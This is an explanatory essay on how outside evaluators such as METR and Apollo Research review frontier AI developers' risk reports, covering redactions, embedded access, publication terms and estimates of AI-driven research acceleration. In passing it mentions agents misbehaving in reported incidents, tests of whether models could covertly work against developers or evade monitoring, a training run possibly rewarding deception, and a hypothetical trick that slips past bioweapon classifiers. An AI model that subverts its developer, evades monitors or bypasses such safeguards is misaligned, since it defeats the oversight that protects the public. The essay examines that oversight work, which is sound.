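METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. METR also saw private information about how staff used the model, its combined score across many benchmarks, and the mistakes it made. This was meaningful further evidence of low risk, but still not enough for METR to accept the conclusion. METR accepted it because of its own evaluations, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially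 automated a dangerous field of science.

There is no evidence from public use for a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already covered an unreleased model, which the company calls "Model 2" and has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator of such a model has to rely on the developer's data or run its own tests inside the company.

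### The factor of 2, August 2026

By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research and development, according to the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to have taken specific steps by that point to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development more fully.

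At the time, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed much less certainty in the private version than in the public one. In the public text, Anthropic said that the speed-up was real "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated, from figures in the private report, that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two"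 would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess, because "not yet" is a fair short answer if the central estimate is below 2 and probably too high. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's later estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October ranged from 1.3 to 3. A reader of the public version would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was some distance from the threshold, while METR knew that the company might already have crossed it.

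In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The private material affected METR's judgment of whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold, but did not overturn the company's conclusion about the level of risk.

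This is the clearest case in the four reviews of the public version differing from the private one on an important point. It is also the hardest to justify on commercial grounds, because a sentence saying that the speed-up might exceed 2 would have revealed very little about how Anthropic achieved it. The compute estimate in the pilot report, by contrast, could have helped a competitor work out how Anthropic trains its models.

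### Redacted passages, answers and underlying data

The redacted passages supplied a fairly small part of what METR learned. In the pilot, they helped METR accept that Anthropic's argument extended to Opus 4.1, but they had little influence on the Opus 4.6 review. METR learned of the survey error, the flawed experiment and the failed scans from correspondence or supplementary documents.

A likely reason is that a developer writes the full report, including the passages it will later cut, to support its own conclusion. An evaluator who reads those passages gets a more detailed version of the same case. By asking questions, the evaluator can test the weak points, and with the underlying data it can do its own calculations. METR could calculate the 1.97 because the private report contained figures as well as a judgement.

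METR's review of another part of the August report was much less deep than the review of the research section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had raised its own risk rating in that section from very low to low, so there was good reason to examine it closely. An announcement that an evaluator "read the unredacted report" could describe either review.

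In the Opus 4.6 review, METR assessed only the five marked redactions. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information that Anthropic had shared in correspondence, some of which was more important to METR's view than the marked passages. If evaluators judged only the visible cuts, a developer could get a good assessment for transparency by leaving awkward material out of the report.

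A developer could fix much of this by moving its answers into the public report. Anthropic sometimes did so. For example, it first gave METR the result of the rare-misbehaviour test privately, then added information to the March version of its report that settled the issue. The public then benefits from the review even if it never sees the correspondence.

### Chemical and biological risks

METR's reviews leave out some of the most serious dangers that Anthropic's reports cover. In its February review, METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's argument depended on the assumption that AI research would be automated before research in those fields, and METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate this closely.

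The biosecurity group SecureBio is better able to fill that gap and has written its own assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports. It describes an arrangement in which the assessor receives all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion about the risk. The reasons for redaction are stronger here than in METR's reviews, because a detailed account of the information a model can provide about pathogens could help an attacker. The public can learn the assessor's conclusion without those details, but must then rely heavily on the assessor's competence.

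Even an unredacted report can omit the most serious problem, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run contractors' chats for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web, which put the number of chats at 133 million, considered this the most serious thing in the report, although most press coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating. Only someone who inspects the systems has much chance of finding such a gap before the developer does.

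### When the developer chooses the evidence

In all these reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument, supplied most of the non-public evidence and answered METR's questions. METR could ask for more, and often got it, but had little way to check whether an answer was complete. It learned of the problems with the side-task experiment from Anthropic. When METR asked in 2025 whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report, Anthropic answered, even though any such complaint would have been against Anthropic.

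A developer can also mislead a reviewer by accident. Anthropic apparently believed the missing survey answer was a "no", and a reviewer who saw only the totals would have repeated the mistake. METR could have checked more of the survey if it had seen the original responses and spoken to the five employees itself.

A developer could have deceived METR fairly easily by sharing only favourable test results, or by writing a "private version" that only looked frank. These reviews are therefore good evidence about whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its factual statements are true, but much weaker evidence about whether those statements are true.

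The private material offers some reassurance about Anthropic's honesty. The company handed over a survey with obvious flaws, admitted to errors in its experiments and shared a private estimate that undercut its public wording. A developer trying to manipulate the review would probably have withheld at least some of this. But this inference covers only one company's conduct in 2025 and 2026, and a reviewer cannot assume that another developer, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, would do the same.

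### Can these findings be applied to other developers?

The best evidence from other companies is METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in its report, none of the four had redacted information important to METR's conclusions. This fits the first two Anthropic reviews and suggests that their result was not unique to Anthropic. However, companies had the right to withdraw silently, and one with damaging secrets would have had the most reason to do so.

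How much is redacted may depend more on the subject of the review than on the company. When METR examined whether a model was likely to sabotage its developer, Anthropic could publish most of the argument and redact technical details that supported it. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the evidence was commercially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate 11-week review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The two reviews had nearly opposite results, even though they involved the same evaluator and developer and took place within eight months of each other. If automated research becomes the main source of risk, the early finding that redactions rarely matter will be a poor guide to later reports.

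Most of these judgements also come from one evaluator, METR, which decided which redactions were reasonable, which issues were significant and when an answer was good enough. No second evaluator has reviewed the same private material and published its own grades. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic because it relies on the company's cooperation. METR's reviews contain enough criticism to show that it does not simply approve what it reads, but a different evaluator might still have been harsher. Anthropic could help test this by giving a second group the same files for one of these reports and having it grade the issues before reading METR's review.

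## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it relied on the information Anthropic sent. An embedded evaluator can search the company's records itself, run its own tests on unreleased models and ask staff about things nobody wrote down. But it also works every day beside the people it is assessing, and it is there only because the company let it in.

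### The four-company pilot

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was a step towards this. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR gave the companies a questionnaire, and they supplied non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress. METR also tested their best internal models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026). Some companies privately reported incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

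METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. That approval came after the private report, so a company could have read what METR had written about it before withdrawing.

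METR says it offered this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but an evaluator that depended less on the companies' goodwill might have tried harder to find out whether those claims were true. Because METR avoided comparisons, readers could not easily tell whether one company was much worse than the others.

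METR says the access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It had an interest in saying so, because the claim comes from a progress report to its supporters, but it gives a good example. METR used information about the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks) to conclude that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which nobody could have established by sending the models questions.

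At about the same time, an Anthropic employee started a separate project that fully embedded one outside evaluator. A METR researcher worked inside the company for some weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents.

The pilot did not set a new minimum for later work. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI updated its answers to key parts of the pilot questionnaire. But METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. Each voluntary project starts with a new negotiation, and the evaluator can lose terms it gained in the last one.

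### METR at Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October goes much further. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

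Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay closed. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification, and each could hide something that matters:

- **Customer data:** Anthropic has duties to its customers, but METR loses records of real use that would make its tests more realistic.
- **Legally privileged information:** any company needs to speak to its lawyers in confidence. However, the more of its discussion of an incident Anthropic conducts through lawyers, the less METR may be able to see.
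- **Model architecture:** Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR therefore has to ask for the kind of information that supported one of the pilot's main findings.

The six METR evaluators have signed binding agreements and work separately from the rest of METR. Their work is hidden even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators are on lower access tiers.

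Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing" access in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic announced the details a month later, but the arrangement still depends on its consent. Ending it would be harder now than during the pilot, because Anthropic has publicly named METR and people would notice and ask why if it removed the team.

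### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI instead agreed on a separate scope with each of its four evaluators, and gives each one the material OpenAI considers relevant to that scope. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, flagged behaviour, monitoring systems |
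| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help OpenAI debug them | Internal models and systems |

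For some questions, this access may be as useful as an employee's. An evaluator who wants to know whether one training run rewarded deception needs the checkpoints and transcripts from that run, and METR can set its own priorities within it. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The weakness is that OpenAI knows in advance where the evaluators will look. The four agreements don't cover problems in other training runs or teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei's September proposal listed that task first for embedded evaluators.

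Apollo Research has six researchers working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had withheld a document for a permitted reason, since an embarrassing document can also contain trade secrets. Apollo's main protection is the right to explain publicly how its work was limited, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the deal.

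That right may be important. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits on Apollo's access could prevent a definitive finding.

### Reports so far

METR published the four-company report in May, its report on the Hugging Face break-in in August, and its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in early November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern the November assessment raised about AI systems building their own successors, and the calls for regulation that followed.

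It is unclear how much the new access at Anthropic contributed to the November report. The review took 11 weeks, so it must have begun well before Anthropic announced the embedding in mid-October.

The OpenAI projects are too recent to judge. Apollo Research plans two reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Even if its four-month project began on the day of the announcement, it would not end until mid-March 2027. The evidence that embedded evaluators find more than outside reviewers still comes mostly from the pilot and the brief Hugging Face investigation.

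### Whom evaluators may question

Engineers may have worries they never wrote down, and evaluators who only read files are likely to miss them. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers see what they are missing.

At OpenAI, Apollo Research can speak to employees the company has approved, and can suggest others. If someone who hasn't been approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal messaging platform, Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet.

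Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do damage. But some of the most useful things an employee could report, such as a manager dismissing a warning in a meeting, may leave no other evidence.

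These rules matter more because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, a few weeks earlier. The company defended the dismissals the following week, on 9 October. Two of the researchers had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI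 told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company did not give more specific reasons.

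Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what either side has published. Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak told METR something that he considered it part of his job to share but OpenAI considered confidential. Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the three warned in their letter that this was already happening.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. An approved list might reassure the people on it, because they know they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't help an employee with a serious concern whom OpenAI has left off. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR called on developers to allow private staff interviews, which CNA lists among its main proposals.

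### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on site to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The comparison with bank examiners is a good argument for having evaluators work inside the company, but METR lacks the authority that examiners have. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank cannot refuse them, choose which regulator sends them, or exclude a category of records because a competitor might learn from it. If they find a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to fix it. METR needs an invitation, works within exclusions that Anthropic set, and can only report what it finds.

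METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings usually stay confidential between the regulator and the bank: it can tell the public what it finds. METR has to rely largely on publication to put pressure on a company, whereas a bank examiner can use legal powers. Publication will work best on a company that cares about its reputation and fears new laws, and less well on one that has decided it can tolerate the criticism.

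### Can six people cover a company?

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with bank supervision counts against Anthropic. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with employee-level access will also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up while some things go unreviewed.

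The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Three researchers had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

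Six people working for four months have about 500 working days between them, which is a large improvement but still very little compared with what a frontier developer produces. But they do not need to read everything. Tax inspectors check a small share of returns, and this still deters fraud because taxpayers do not know whose returns will be checked. A small team can have a similar effect if it chooses what to examine without warning. METR's broad access at Anthropic should make this possible, while OpenAI's agreed scopes mostly rule it out.

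The size of METR's team hardly matters if it reports a serious failure at Anthropic, but readers need to know how much it examined if it reports finding nothing alarming.

### Does closeness erode independence?

Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before its evaluators began working inside the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if the rules for financial auditors applied.

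Sharing an office could make this worse. People find it harder to criticise colleagues they like, and an evaluator who depends on informal help may hesitate to publish something that would end it. The best evidence of this pressure is METR's admission that the need for good relations affected its choices in the pilot, even though it was dealing with four companies at once.

The same admissions suggest that the pressure mainly affected redactions and minor claims. METR has also published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed, including its verdict in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. But METR did that work as an outside reviewer. A team that has shared an office with Anthropic's staff for a year may behave differently, and nobody has been able to test this yet.

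Both companies have taken some precautions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The separation between the embedded team and the rest of METR protects Anthropic's secrets but does not distance the team from Anthropic. It may even remove a safeguard, because it keeps the evidence from METR colleagues outside the office, who are well placed to notice if the team has become too sympathetic. Rotating the six, as bank regulators do with their examiners, would reduce the risk, but evaluators would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

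## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

An evaluator usually signs a contract before a developer shows it anything confidential, and that contract determines what the evaluator may publish. Without legal powers, evaluators depend on these publication terms for most of their influence.

### Six possible terms

Imagine that a developer claims its classifiers block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. An evaluator sends 200 such requests and the classifiers let 30 through, all of which used the same trick. The evaluator concludes that the safeguard is much weaker than the developer claimed. The developer replies that the trick and the 15% failure rate are confidential. The public would then learn very different things under different contracts:

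| Term | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| No publication | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to mention the test |
| Publication with the developer's approval | Whatever the developer accepts, perhaps "an outside evaluator tested our classifiers and suggested improvements" |
| Redaction that the evaluator may not mention | A report that describes the test without the failure rate or the trick, and with no sign that anything is missing |
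| Redaction that the evaluator may disclose | "The safeguard is much weaker than claimed. The developer removed the failure rate and the method, and our conclusion depends on both." |
| Redaction that the evaluator may also contest in public | The same, plus "We think the developer should have published the failure rate, which would not help an attacker." |
| Free publication after a fixed delay | The whole finding, but 90 days later |

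The right to disclose redactions makes the biggest difference to readers. Without it, they can easily mistake a partial report for a complete one. Readers who know that the contract allows hidden cuts also have to distrust every report written under it, even those the developer didn't cut. An honest developer therefore benefits from letting the evaluator disclose redactions.

When an evaluator publicly contests a redaction, readers learn of the disagreement but can't judge who is right, because the evidence is still missing. The right to contest redactions probably has its main effect earlier, when a developer that expects a public complaint thinks harder about what to cut.

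Free publication after a delay is the strongest term in the long run, but not always the most useful. In 90 days the developer could close the hole, and the evaluator could then describe the trick with much less danger. But someone deciding today whether to trust the classifiers would be better off with a redacted warning now than a complete report in three months. A delay also doesn't help much with information that stays sensitive for years, such as how a company trains its models. A contract could let the evaluator publish its conclusion immediately and the details later. However, none of the agreements described below gives the evaluator a right to publish everything.

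### Secrecy, approval and hidden cuts

METR's earliest work with developers was close to the bottom of this scale. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR ran its pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect the companies' release decisions either. METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

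When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it could write a long public report, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Lucas Sato of METR later said the redactions covered details and specific wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that OpenAI had received on 1 August. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers learned about as much from this as they would have if METR had had a right to disclose redactions. However, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have approved a statement that the redactions did affect the conclusions. METR worked under a similar approval clause when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

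METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, later ran a pilot at OpenAI under terms that did not let them disclose redactions independently. If a report written under those terms mentions no redactions, readers cannot take that as evidence that there were none.

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in illustrates a kind of influence that none of the six terms covers. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters article in The Indian Express, describes how METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had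 affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. A right to disclose redactions covers only the passages a developer removes, not sentences that the evaluator softened or never wrote because it wanted the company to invite it back.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But the same Reuters report cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, and that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

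These sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators that had worked with Anthropic before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

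Neither reply rules out that the companies made tougher demands a week earlier. Anthropic was describing its "current conversations", and it confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's denial concerned approval of the full text, but a company that decides which facts count as confidential can still control much of what an evaluator publishes. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, where they usually protect product plans and source code, but in an evaluation the confidential information may include the reason a model is dangerous.

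Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under the Biden administration, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. Evaluators tried to improve their bargaining position by publishing a joint letter in September that set minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it. If one evaluator refuses a bad clause, the developer may hire another, but this is harder if all the credible evaluators insist on the same terms.

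### METR's terms and Anthropic's three tiers

METR published its own terms on 14 October. It asked developers to allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. It accepts that developers may redact non-public information, but in return it wants the right to tell readers whether a developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

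The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which a Reuters report carried by NDTV describes:

- **First tier:** the evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** the evaluator has access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

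METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can require only "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR may question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms give METR more freedom than the ones it had published the day before, because it can object to a redaction as well as disclose that one was made. But Anthropic can still insist on the redaction after METR objects, so the "narrowly defined" limit will constrain Anthropic little unless the written definition is precise.

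SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Because the chapter covers these weapons, Anthropic has a good reason to check SecureBio's review before publication. As a general policy, though, the first tier has two weaknesses. It gives the least freedom to publish to the evaluators with the least confidential information to leak. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier may also suspect that a gentle first review would help.

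OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but, as with access, it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's right to publish is weaker in one respect because, according to thezvi, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce therefore cannot report on the subject about which the public has the least evidence of its own.

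### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best example of how these terms work, because METR had a lot of access and Anthropic redacted a lot. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic treats the project as separate from METR's embedding. METR could disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

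METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether something would soon slow it down. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount the AI agents spent on them;
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, and on the computing power it uses for training;
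- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI systems had done autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with important staff.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met METR frequently, collected data and commented on the analysis. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects that the two sides had agreed in advance, but left out particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR's full report therefore had gaps before Anthropic redacted anything.

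### The estimate of doubled progress

METR concluded that, on tasks with clear criteria for success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also thought AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes had probably been important in late 2025.

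The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny gives METR's 95% confidence interval for this ratio as 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes METR chose the right way to analyse the data. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

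The result also depends partly on models the public cannot use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes that the newest internal models raised an Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one large jump and no lasting change in speed.

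Staff reports also suggested that AI was speeding up research, but they are weak evidence of how much. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the company overall is progressing only twice as fast, these employees are either overestimating the effect or speeding up tasks that were not holding the research back. METR found the answers consistent with a doubling of the company's pace but hard to interpret.

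### What readers had to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR says it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had received, so METR published a summary instead. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to hide.

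METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table, together with notes elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but not what it contained.

This is a serious problem because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. The public cannot weigh the evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach a different conclusion. METR acknowledges that the report does not make the evidence transparent, and says people therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal when so much is at stake.

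Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment accepted the doubling, but some did not. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. An outside expert could normally examine the evidence and decide which side to agree with, but here has to guess how good the minority's reasons were.

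The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, including the alternative that gave 1.4. But thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion about bottlenecks that might prevent further acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. The conclusion about bottlenecks may matter more than the doubling for deciding how urgently to act, because a steady doubling is easier to prepare for than a rate that keeps rising.

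thezvi reads the redaction notice as a hint that METR's private case was stronger than its public one. That is possible, since METR considered the hidden evidence more informative. But informative evidence can also make a conclusion less certain, and METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The notice tells readers that the missing material was important without telling them which way it pointed.

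Still, METR's right to mention redactions was valuable. Without it, readers would probably have assumed the benchmark index was METR's main evidence and judged the report accordingly. If the report had needed Anthropic's approval, readers would also have wondered whether Anthropic had softened the central estimate.

### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, answered the criticism on the day METR published. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster",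 which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

The second reason is a serious one. If a training method doubles the speed of progress, publishing a description of it could speed up every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards. People who want AI development to slow down have more reason than most to keep such a method secret.

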